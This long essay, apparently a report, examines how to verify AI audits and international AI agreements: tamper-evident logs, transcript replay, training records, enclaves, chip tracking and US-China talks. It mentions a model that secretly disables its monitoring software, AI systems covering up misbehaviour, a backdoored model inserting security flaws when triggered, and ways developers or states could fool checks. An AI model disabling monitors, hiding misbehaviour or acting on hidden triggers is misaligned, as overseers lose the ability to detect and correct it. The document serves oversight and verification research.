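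A developer could let auditors explore a model's activations freely on its premises and restrict only what they export. Researchers needed deep access to obtain the findings about o3 and Mythos Preview, but the findings themselves are just a few percentages. Exploring freely would give auditors a much better chance of finding something unexpected, though export restrictions can't stop them from remembering what they see. Auditors would also need to export enough evidence to convince readers who weren't there.

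*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds agreement among academics that deeper access allows more scrutiny and that secure facilities can make that access easier to provide. It also notes that some trade-offs remain and that the facilities in use lag behind what is possible. Brundage and colleagues observe that access still depends on the developer's discretion and that outsiders often get only an API.

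A sealed facility is also a poor place to study how a developer uses a model internally. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that most outside evaluations haven't included access to developers' live internal systems, which makes it hard to judge whether the developers' safeguards work. Whatever limits the two sides agree on, the audit report should list the tools the auditor could use and the results that weren't allowed to leave the facility.

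## Whether shared records are authentic and complete

Auditors get much of their information about a developer from records, such as transcripts, logs, test results and training records. A developer may also show them a model it built to demonstrate a failure. An auditor who is sure which model it is examining still has to decide how far to trust these records.

### Authenticity, completeness and provenance

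A record is authentic if the events happened as recorded. A set of records is complete if it leaves out nothing relevant to the question. An object's provenance is the history of how it came to exist.

Authentic records can still mislead if they are incomplete. Suppose a developer gives a model the same dangerous request 5,000 times, and the model refuses 4,995 times and complies five times. The developer could publish 20 of the refusals, while an employee could leak the five failures. All 25 transcripts would be authentic, but readers could not learn from either set that the model complied in 0.1 per cent of attempts.

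A single alarming transcript is weak evidence about how often a model misbehaves. If a model misbehaves once in 1,000 attempts on average, anyone who runs it 5,000 times has a 99 per cent chance of seeing at least one case. A model that misbehaves in half of all attempts could produce the same transcript. Readers need to know how many attempts the developer made and how it chose the transcript. They also need to know how the transcript was produced, because a hidden system prompt may have told the model to misbehave.

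A carefully worded statement can also mislead by omission. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR, which read both versions, calculated from one of the private indicators that research was moving 1.97 times as fast. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but readers couldn't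 see how close that estimate was to two.

### Tamper-evident logs

A signed log entry can still be false. An independent time-stamping service can also sign the entry's hash together with the date, which proves that the entry existed by then. However, a developer could get time stamps for several versions and later present only the one that suits it.

In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If someone changes entry 40 in a log of 1,000 entries, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 41. To hide the change, they have to recalculate every later entry, which a computer can do in moments. The chain is useful only if someone else holds a recent hash. An auditor who receives the latest hash every evening can detect changes to earlier days, but the developer can still alter or delete anything logged since the last hash was sent. A developer could also keep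 two chains, one for the auditor and one for a regulator, unless it has to publish the latest hash where both can see it.

Many logs contain customers' data or trade secrets, but a hash tree lets the developer reveal one entry and keep the others hidden. The developer adds a random number to each entry, hashes the entries, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left. For 1,048,576 entries this takes 20 rounds, so the developer can prove that an entry belongs to the log by revealing the entry, its random number and 20 other hashes. If the developer publishes the final hash before the auditor picks entries at random, the developer can't choose to show only entries that make it look good.

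None of these methods can reveal an event that nobody logged. An auditor can look for missing events by comparing the log with an independent count. If the log lists 48,000 requests and a meter on the network counted 50,000, the developer must explain the difference. The meter must be outside the developer's control, and it can't count activity on other networks.

The AI systems may also interfere with the evidence. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems are starting to cover up misbehaviour, and recommended treating the tools that record their actions as security-critical. One precaution is to send each log entry immediately to a machine that the AI system can't change.

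Even if a log is complete, investigators who rely on AI agents to analyze it could overlook an important event. The investigators of the attack on Hugging Face had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They admitted that these agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", according to Mother Jones. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' reports were often wrong or overconfident, or left out key details.

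### Replaying a transcript

An auditor can test a transcript by recomputing the reply on a trusted copy of the committed model with the original seed. This exposes a developer that edited the reply or wrote it by hand.

The comparison has to allow for rounding differences between machines. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* describes a test in which Anthropic's researchers compared 192 replies from ordinary software with the whole-number model behind FlashProve, the company's proof system. No reply matched the whole-number model's first choice at every word. An auditor who required exact matches would therefore have rejected all 192, even though they could all have come from an honest service.

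A developer could avoid this problem by producing important transcripts with the provable version from the start. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), each proof is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check. An auditor could therefore check 1,000 short transcripts in less than five hours. But Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that the system handles at most 1,024 tokens, which rules out most records of an AI agent's work.

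Even an exact replay doesn't show how many times the developer ran the model before choosing a transcript. Suppose a model gives a shocking answer for one seed in 10,000. A developer can test tens of thousands of seeds and submit only the transcript it wants, and the replay will match. To prevent this, the auditor can supply a random number after the developer has fixed the prompt, and the two sides can calculate the seed from the number and the prompt.

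Replay also doesn't verify that the input is authentic. If a developer forges an email that tells an agent to delete files, the committed model may delete them again when the auditor replays the transcript. The auditor would have confirmed the model's response to the email, but not that anyone sent it.

### Training records that a checker partly reruns

To establish a model's provenance, an auditor needs to know what data and training steps produced it. Zero-knowledge proofs of training are too slow for large language models. In an approach that needs less computation, the developer keeps checkpoints, the order of the data and the training settings, and a checker reruns a few stretches of training to see whether each leads from one checkpoint to the next.

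Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced a version of this method, called proof of learning, in 2021. To save work, the checker reruns only the steps at which the weights changed most. They argued that forging a record would take at least as much work as real training, but other researchers soon found ways to do it with less. In 2023 Congyu Fang and colleagues, including several of the inventors, described attacks that took even less work and succeeded against many settings of the checker. They concluded that nobody could prove such a method secure without a better understanding of how training works.

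Also in 2023, Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed "proof of training data", which covers the content of the data as well as the effort spent on training. Their checks rely on a model doing slightly better on text it has just seen. If a checkpoint shows no such improvement on the data the developer says it was just trained on, the record is probably false. In their experiments, the checks caught every attack then known from research on proof of learning. However, the checks start from the data in the record, so a small amount of unlisted data would be harder to find.

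Jin and colleagues distinguish between records that are unaltered and records that come from honest training. Matching hashes show only that nobody has changed the stored numbers since the provider committed to them, so a provider could invent numbers, hash them and pass this check. To detect this, their system reruns selected blocks of the calculation in an enclave, which shows whether honest training would have produced those numbers.

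The blocks form a grid, with the model's layers along one side and the training steps along the other. If a model has 80 layers and trains for 3,000 steps, and each block covers four layers for three steps, the grid has 20,000 blocks. A provider that secretly swaps in different weights between two steps has to falsify only 20 blocks, one for each group of layers. An auditor who checks 300 random blocks has about a 26 per cent chance of finding a falsified block, and would have to check about 14 per cent of the grid for a 95 per cent chance. Checking the blocks where the weights change most would find a sudden swap more quickly, but the provider could make the change gradually over many steps.

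Jin and colleagues designed their system for customers who supply the data and pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model. They assume the customer trusts the published hash of the original model. An auditor investigating the developer's own model can't assume this, and may have to trace the record back to the random weights training started from.

### A model shown to a rival

Suppose a developer shows a rival a model that secretly disables the software monitoring it. The developer says that ordinary training produced this behaviour and urges the rival to slow down. The rival suspects that the developer trained the model to misbehave in order to frighten competitors.

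Replaying transcripts or letting the rival ask its own questions could show that the behaviour is real, but not where it came from. The rival has reason to suspect that the behaviour was planted, because researchers often train models to misbehave in order to study them. In 2024, for example, Anthropic's researchers described a model they had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. They were testing whether standard safety training could remove this behaviour, and it failed to. That result was useful even though the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves.

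How much the provenance matters depends on what the developer claims:

| The developer's claim | Value of the evidence if the developer planted the behaviour |
|---|---|
| The monitoring software can miss this behaviour | Still good |
| Safety training may not remove it | Still useful, though behaviour that arises by itself may be easier to remove |
| Ordinary training can produce it | None |
| It is common in models now in use | None |

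For the third claim, the developer could offer a training record that it committed to before it discovered the behaviour. The rival could read the data and have a checker rerun parts of the training. This would make a crude trick difficult, but the developer may have trained 1,000 models and shown the only one that went wrong, so the rival would need records of the other runs too. The rival also couldn't tell from the records what the developer intended, because a training task that accidentally rewards cheating may look just like one designed to reward it.

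The rival would get more convincing evidence by repeating the training on its own machines, perhaps starting from a public model. If the same behaviour appears, the rival no longer has to trust the developer's records, but it must still read the data and tasks to check that they don't teach the behaviour directly. If the behaviour doesn't appear, the result is less clear, because the behaviour may depend on the size of the model or on a detail that the developer left out. The developer may also refuse to share the method because it would help the rival build better models. The developer could then demonstrate the effect on a small model with an older method, though the rival might reasonably doubt that the result applies to larger models.

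### The auditor in a box

Developers may be more willing to submit records to a machine than to a person who will remember them. Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to summarise or analyse information that is too sensitive to share directly. A 2026 proposal called the "auditor in a box" puts an open-weight language model inside an enclave to do this. An audit runs as follows:

1. The two sides write a plan that lists the inputs, every piece of code, every instruction to the language model and the permitted outputs. Both sign it.
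2. Each side checks the enclave's attestation and sends its encrypted data.
3. The enclave carries out the plan and releases only the agreed output, which can be a single yes or no.
4. If the answer is a false alarm, the accused side can appeal by submitting more evidence or proposing another question that would clear it up. The model judges the appeal inside the enclave, also under signed instructions.

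A public ledger records each appeal and its outcome, so it shows repeated rejections when a developer keeps rewording its evidence until the model accepts it. An honest developer should need only an occasional correction.

The designers seem too optimistic in believing that this process can resolve almost any dispute. They expect a wrongly accused party to have both the evidence and a reason to produce it, but the evidence may not exist, for example if the developer has to show that it never did something. A developer that forged its original records could also forge the evidence for its appeal. Also, nobody appeals when the model fails to detect a real violation.

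Because the language model is public, a developer can test texts on its own copy until one fools it. A secret model would be harder to fool, but its owner could have trained it to leak secrets through its answers, for instance by raising a false alarm whenever the developer uses a certain training method. Limiting each answer to one bit keeps this leak small. The two sides could also use five models from different suppliers and release only the majority's answer, so that at least three suppliers would have to collude.

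The proposal also distinguishes positive commitments from negative ones. In a positive commitment, the developer shows that an agreed check ran, such as a search of its training data for personal information. In a negative commitment, it shows that nothing relevant happened outside the check, such as training on data that never entered the enclave. Attestation can support the positive commitment, but it does not cover machines outside the enclave.

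The designers rely on people for the negative commitment. An auditor works inside the company for a time, learns how its systems fit together and decides which questions to ask. The auditor turns each question into a plan that the enclave runs repeatedly, releasing perhaps one bit of information a week. The auditor later returns to confirm that the checks are still connected to the company's real systems and to look for new questions.

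Return visits are sensible, especially if the developer can't predict them. But they provide a negative commitment only if the auditor can see the whole system, which the investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not do at first. A developer could also move forbidden work elsewhere between visits. The designers have built a working prototype that runs example plans in a real enclave, which shows the software is practical. Testing the negative commitment would require a trial in which a company tried to hide something.

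### METR's redacted report on Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed staff, and had access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI, again with great uncertainty.

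Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR reports that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for the conclusions about risk. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic can require only narrow redactions from METR's embedded team, which works under a separate arrangement.

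Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers move faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said publishing the causes of the speed-up would increase the risks that worry METR. This is a serious reason for redacting, but readers can't judge whether it applies to each redaction.

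A reader who has only the published report can verify a few things. METR and Anthropic agree about the access and the redactions, so there is little reason to doubt that METR saw the data it describes. The reader can also compare METR's estimate of the speed-up with the figure of 1.7 times that Anthropic had earlier published with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR used Anthropic's own index of test results and found a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It explained that its figure is higher because it includes unreleased models. The two figures are compatible, but both depend on Anthropic's data, and outsiders can't test the unreleased models.

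The reader can verify much less about the causes or the future. METR found no major obstacle that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but said it was not confident in this conclusion. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team could have reached a different conclusion from it.

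Readers have to rely on METR's judgement for these claims, and there are some grounds for trusting it. In informal votes, staff estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster. METR treated these votes as very weak evidence, even though they were authentic. KSL reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. It is less clear which result Anthropic would have preferred. The finding was awkward for the company because its chief executive had just called for a slowdown, but it may have appealed to investors shortly before the company planned to sell shares to the public.

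Redactions do less damage when an auditor reviews a report the company wrote. For a review published in October 2025, METR read the redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, so it could judge whether the public version left out anything that mattered to the argument. In the 2026 assessment, METR wrote the report itself, and nobody independent of both organisations has told the public whether the redacted evidence supports it.

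Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for AI audits. An auditor can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible. They describe the lowest as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for all frontier developers.

METR and Anthropic could still make the redacted report easier to check without publishing its secrets. They could publish a commitment to the full version now and release the text once it is no longer sensitive, so readers could confirm that nobody had rewritten it. In the meantime, a regulator or a second evaluator could read it in confidence and say publicly whether the evidence supports the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues propose giving unredacted audit reports to company boards and, in some cases, regulators. The regulator or second evaluator should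 also see the underlying data, because the commitment would fix only the text of the report, and METR obtained its data from Anthropic.

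## Verification between states that trust no common party

METR and Anthropic could let an American regulator read the redacted evidence, since both have to obey American law. Two rival governments have no comparable authority over them both. If one leaks the other's secrets, no court can punish it, and the state whose secrets were leaked can only retaliate or leave the agreement.

Here the state that owns the model is the host, and the state that checks it is the inspector. Most of the arrangements described so far depend on a company that both sides trust. The Gemini pilot, for example, ran on Intel and NVIDIA hardware in Google's cloud. China would be unlikely to trust that setup, just as the United States would be unlikely to trust chips from China's Huawei. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the world's most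 advanced AI chips, which makes new chips easier to count but doesn't make the company neutral. Both sides also have intelligence services that could bribe technicians, alter equipment on its way to a site or put spies on an inspection team.

### What the host and the inspector each need to know

When a device inspects a secret object, the host must know that the device reveals only the agreed result, and the inspector must know that the result is correct.

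Suppose the device is a box with a green light for "pass" and a red light for "fail". If the host builds it, a hidden switch could turn on the green light even when the result should be "fail". If the inspector builds it, a hidden memory chip could record the host's secrets. The inspector can't take the box home afterwards to look for a switch, because by then it may contain those secrets. Both sides therefore have to examine the box before the inspection and guard it until they use it.

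### How arms control met the two demands

Nuclear inspectors have worked on this problem for decades. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile, which carried three warheads, but allowed the similar SS-25, which carried one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes equipment that experts developed to tell missile types apart by the neutrons each gives off. The host would not let the inspector see a more detailed measurement, because it could reveal how a warhead is designed.

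An information barrier takes the detailed measurement, compares it with an agreed standard and shows only a red or green light. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such devices between 1996 and 2002, and Britain and Norway later developed a prototype together. To satisfy both sides, the host and the inspector can design the barrier jointly from simple parts and build ten identical units. The inspector picks one at random to measure with and takes several others apart. If the host has tampered with a single unit, the chance that the inspector will measure with it is only 1 in 10. If the host has tampered with all ten, the inspector has a good chance of finding out.

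The agreed standard can be an attribute, such as containing more than a certain amount of plutonium, but a lump of plutonium in a box would also pass. A stricter method is to measure one warhead that both sides accept as genuine and require the others to match that measurement, called the template. The template is secret too, so the two sides have to lock it up jointly to prevent the inspector from reading it and the host from replacing it.

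In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston published a method that avoids recording the secret at all, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*. The inspector shines neutrons through the warhead, and detectors behind it count those that get through. Before the test, the host secretly loads each detector with a starting count, chosen so that a genuine warhead brings every detector to the same total. With three detectors and an agreed total of 100, the numbers could be:

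| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting count loaded by the host | 80 | 50 | 65 |
| Neutrons through a genuine warhead | 20 | 50 | 35 |
| **Total for a genuine warhead** | **100** | **100** | **100** |
| Neutrons through a fake | 30 | 50 | 35 |
| **Total for the fake** | **110** | **100** | **100** |

The inspector sees only the totals. They cannot learn the warhead's shape or materials from three readings of 100, since any warhead would produce those readings given the right starting counts.

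A dishonest host could load the detectors with 70, 50 and 65, so that the fake reaches 100 on every detector. To prevent this, the host must bring two loaded sets, and the inspector tosses a coin to decide which set goes behind the template and which behind the warhead under test. If the host has prepared one set for the genuine template and the other for a fake, they end up behind the wrong objects half the time. The first detector then reads 90 for the template and 110 for the fake. The host's chance of getting through ten rounds undetected is 1 in 1,024.

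Random variation in the neutron counts could also reveal the secret. A count that averages 20 typically varies by about 4.5, the square root of 20. If the host set every starting count to exactly 80, the totals would also vary by about 4.5, and the inspector could infer the 20. The host therefore varies the starting counts randomly, so that each total varies by about 10, as an ordinary count averaging 100 would.

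The detectors can be tubes of tiny droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them, and they have no electronics in which to hide a switch. In 2016 Sébastien Philippe and colleagues showed in a laboratory that such detectors could compare objects made of metal blocks. The experiment supports the principle, although it didn't involve a real warhead. The secrecy also holds only if the items match. An inspector who sees a total of 110 learns something about the difference, so an honest host that aligned its warhead badly could reveal part of the design.

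### Why a model is harder to inspect than a warhead

Matching two models is much easier than matching two warheads, because equal hashes show that the models are identical, without neutrons or starting counts. But a computer has to read the file and calculate the hash, and a host that controls the computer can make it display any hash. The two demands on an information barrier therefore apply to that computer too.

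Making sure the template is genuine is a bigger problem. An inspector can pick a warhead from a missile on active duty and be fairly confident that it is genuine, because a state that filled its missiles with fakes would weaken its own defence. For a model, the nearest equivalent is for inspectors to arrive without notice, choose a server doing real work and hash the weights it is using. This could work for a public chatbot, but a state could run an ordinary model on most of its servers and keep a stronger one for its army and spies, on machines that foreign inspectors are not allowed to approach.

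A model is also harder to account for than a warhead because it can be copied. Once a warhead has matched the template, inspectors can seal it in a container and be sure that its plutonium isn't anywhere else. Sealing a drive that holds a model doesn't rule out an identical copy running in another city.

Inspectors therefore have to track something physical, and chips are the best candidate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) limits its proposals to uses that need thousands of AI chips for several months, such as training a leading model or serving it to the public. But the ten chips needed to run a 744-gigabyte model fit in two servers. A chip count is unlikely to find two servers, so a treaty that relies on counting chips can't rule out a hidden copy. It can only make it hard to train a new model secretly or use the copy on a large scale.

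### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. The inspector has to confirm that the host has described its declared work accurately, that this work obeys the rules, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres. A host that wants to cheat will do so where the inspector is weakest. If the inspector has a 95 per cent chance of catching a violation in each of the first three tasks but only a 30 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre, the scheme has roughly a 30 per cent chance of catching a careful cheat.

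They propose six layers of checks, each meant to cover all four tasks independently, so that a failure in one layer doesn't ruin the scheme:

- **Security features in the AI chips** keep signed records of what each chip has run.
- **Network taps** log samples of the data that passes between chips, for comparison with the declared work.
- **Sensors** measure power use, heat or electromagnetic signals, while trusted computers rerun parts of the declared work.
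- **Whistleblower programmes** give employees a safe, narrow channel for reporting violations.
- **Interviews** look for inconsistencies between what different employees say.
- **Intelligence agencies** do what they already do, without needing the host's cooperation.

A chip's security features would reveal the most about what it is doing, but Baker and colleagues doubt that those in current or next-generation chips can withstand attacks by a state. They point out that Intel counted 55 flaws found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of these features. Makers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after the chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

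Taps and sensors are separate devices, so states could add some of them to existing chips and design them for security rather than speed. Sensors are imprecise, however. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. If the inspector's estimate could be wrong by 5 per cent, the host could hide 360,000 chip-hours, the equivalent of 500 chips running all month. The strongest taps would capture all the traffic between chips, but manufacturers would have to redesign some of the surrounding hardware to make this possible. Inspectors also can't learn anything useful from encrypted traffic unless the host shares the key.

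The three layers that rely on people need little new technology, and they work because large AI projects employ so many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 287 people had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, and they decided independently, the chance of at least one report would be 94 per cent. With a loyal team of 20, it would be 18 per cent. Baker and colleagues expect these layers to weaken if AI takes over more of the work, though people would still have to build and maintain the data centres.

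They reviewed the literature, interviewed 18 experts, and found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified. This is encouraging but still theoretical, and they say that many of the technologies don't exist yet or still need testing against determined attackers.

### Trusted clusters and neutral facilities

Rerunning the host's work requires computers that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues describe a "trusted cluster" that divides control between the two sides. The inspector supplies, protects and operates the machines, so it can trust the results. The host controls the room around them. It supervises the operators, searches everyone who leaves, blocks radio signals and lets out only a small, agreed amount of data, so weights brought into the room can't leave it.

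The host may also be able to check the message that leaves. If the two sides have agreed to rerun a certain calculation, the host can work out the correct result beforehand and block any message that differs from it, so the inspector can't hide anything in the message. If the inspector's test is secret, the host can't work out the result beforehand, so it has to limit the message to something like "pass" or "fail".

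Both sides can protect themselves against doctored equipment by choosing machines at random. Suppose the inspector buys 20 servers at random from ordinary stock in several countries, and an intelligence agency has altered 1 in 1,000 of the machines on sale. The inspector has about a 2 per cent chance of buying at least one altered machine. The host could pick a few of the 20 to take apart before it lets the rest in. After the inspection, the host would have to keep the machines that had held the weights.

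Random choice doesn't help against a flaw that the manufacturer has put in every chip. If the inspector distrusts the maker of the host's chips, it can ask the host to convert its program to run on the inspector's own type of chip and compare the results. Simulating the host's chip on other hardware would avoid the conversion, but one expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated the overhead at around 10,000 times.

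The two states could also build a facility in a neutral country, with guards from both. This would make it harder for the host to expel the inspector during a dispute. But the host would have to send its weights abroad, where the neutral country's intelligence service might also try to steal them. A pair of trusted clusters, one in each country, seems better for weights, since each host keeps custody of its own weights and has the same power to obstruct the other.

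### Guarantees built into the hardware

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, is a secure processor attached to an AI chip. Scher and Thiergart explain that the processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips the AI chip may communicate with. A sealed case could destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. Their survey of verification methods comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants states to halt the race to superintelligence.

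Some versions would also enforce the rules. A chip could slow down unless it regularly received a new signed licence, so a chip smuggled into a secret data centre would soon be almost useless. This would help with hidden data centres more than any method that only covers known ones. It would also let whoever signs the licences disable a rival's computers, which neither the United States nor China is likely to accept. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. They also describe a milder version in which the host issues its own licences and the inspector can see but not veto them.

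Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version of FlexHEG in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) still listed FlexHEG among the mechanisms that need research and development, along with proof of training and attestation of what a chip is running. According to its classification, most of the mechanisms that states could soon use are for monitoring or paperwork, and the ones a treaty most needs are not ready.

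Simpler devices would be easier to vet. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway that sits on the link between a data centre and the outside world and records the traffic for later checks. This would require far fewer devices than putting one on every chip. The design is only schematic so far, and it would miss work that involves no outside traffic, such as work on data carried in on a drive.

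Scher and Thiergart favour limiting such a link as well as watching it. For example, groups of 128 chips could have fast connections within each group and a very slow one to the outside. At 1 megabyte a second, the slow link could send about 250,000 tokens of text a second, which is plenty for answering questions. But groups training a model together have to exchange updates to its weights, and 744 gigabytes of updates would take more than eight days to send. The limit would be less effective if researchers found ways to train with much less communication, and Scher and Thiergart regard such progress as one of the main difficulties for verification.

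### Finding hidden data centres

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings, because few companies make the chips and many small sites can do the work of one large one. Inspectors would record chips as they leave the factory and later ask to see a random sample. If a state had diverted 1 per cent of its chips, a sample of 300 would usually include at least one that it could not produce.

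Chips could also prove roughly where they are. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server's challenge within 4 milliseconds can be no more than 400 kilometres away. A cheat could make a chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but to make it seem nearer they would have to extract the chip's private key and have another machine near the server answer in its place.

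Both methods fail for chips that aren't on the list. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) covers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether someone could break an agreement by using consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors. A state could also make chips in a secret factory, or fail to declare chips it bought before tracking began.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could in principle hide the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips under the sea. Inspectors would have a fair chance of noticing the construction and perhaps the maintenance, but a completed site would be much harder to detect. An underground site would be the easier choice, since the state could disguise the digging as mining, supply power off the grid and repair the machines more easily.

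Researchers disagree about how often such a project would stay secret. In *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, MIRI considers it highly unlikely that anyone could hide a large training run spread over many sites. Baker and colleagues think a well-hidden or scattered data centre would be hard to find with satellite images and visits to suspicious sites, but that whistleblowers and chip tracking could still reveal it. These views are compatible if the inventory of chips is nearly complete, but MIRI seems overconfident if it isn't.

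The table compares the main options:

| Option | Readiness | Cost in secrecy | Remaining route for a cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site, with cameras | Possible now | Location and size of data centres, and whatever visitors notice | Chips that were never on the list |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Possible with little preparation | Employees may say too much | A small, loyal team |
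| Sensors and a trusted cluster | Needs development | The cluster reads the host's models and data, but releases very little | Work hidden within the margin of error, or done elsewhere |
| FlexHEG | Needs development | A flawed device could spy on the chip or sabotage it | Chips without the device |
| Security features in the AI chips | Needs development, and perhaps new chips | Small if the chip is sound, but very large if it has a backdoor | A flaw in the chip, or older chips |
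| Neutral facility | States would have to build and test it | Weights leave the host's territory | Any model the host doesn't bring |

All of them leave room for a copy on a few undeclared servers.

### Whether to start inspecting now

Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. For example, inspectors could count chips and install cameras immediately. Delay would make a later inventory less reliable, because more chips would enter use without a record. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100 chips in 2024, up from half a million the year before. They also expect violations to become easier as chips improve and training methods need fewer of them.

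A serious argument for waiting is that an inspector who walks through a data centre learns things unrelated to the treaty. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that every additional measure of assurance may expose valuable information. AI tools that help inspectors detect a violation make this worse, because they also help them infer secrets from the same data. If the two sides withhold information to prevent this, some doubt remains, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks.

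*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* predicts that it will not be enough to check only how much computing went into a model, or how a state divides its chips between training models and running them. A government that slows its own AI programme on weak evidence that its rival has done the same could be worse off than with no agreement.

These objections are much stronger against inspecting what the chips compute than against counting them. Baker and colleagues note that a list of data centres is less sensitive than the models inside, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. States could therefore start counting chips and interviewing staff now, while keeping inspectors away from weights and code until they have a trusted cluster that has withstood serious attacks. Until then, an agreement should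 contain only rules that can be checked by counting chips, such as a limit on the size of data centres. If states wait for perfect hardware before doing anything, they may lose track of where the chips are.

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), also relies heavily on tracking chips. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits how much computing anyone may use to train a model. The coalition would also restrict dangerous AI research, which is much harder to verify by tracking chips because researchers can develop ideas without many of them.

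### What the United States and China have agreed

In September 2026 the United States and China announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two governments to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

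Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination to guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control. The next day, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved.

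By late November neither the US nor China appeared to have announced any terms for verification, such as inspections, a shared count of chips or a joint test facility. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the military understanding. That promise would be especially hard to check, because a model's weights don't show whether an officer has to approve its decisions. Even a genuine log of approvals wouldn't show whether the officer had considered each decision before approving it.

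The incident channel requires much less trust, but it still needs rules. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

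American export controls could make verification easier or harder. They keep the most advanced chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to accept inspectors. But Bessent says China is ordering few of the NVIDIA chips it is still allowed to buy because it is trying to build its own, though he thinks it is probably many years behind. If China succeeds, inspectors will need access to its factories as well as to the records of TSMC and NVIDIA.

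Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* predicts a layered process lasting at least one to two years rather than a single arms control treaty. It notes that China has no agency with clear authority to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models, and that the American evaluation process is voluntary, contested and incomplete. Each government would have to decide who represents it before the two countries' experts could begin designing a device that both sides trust.
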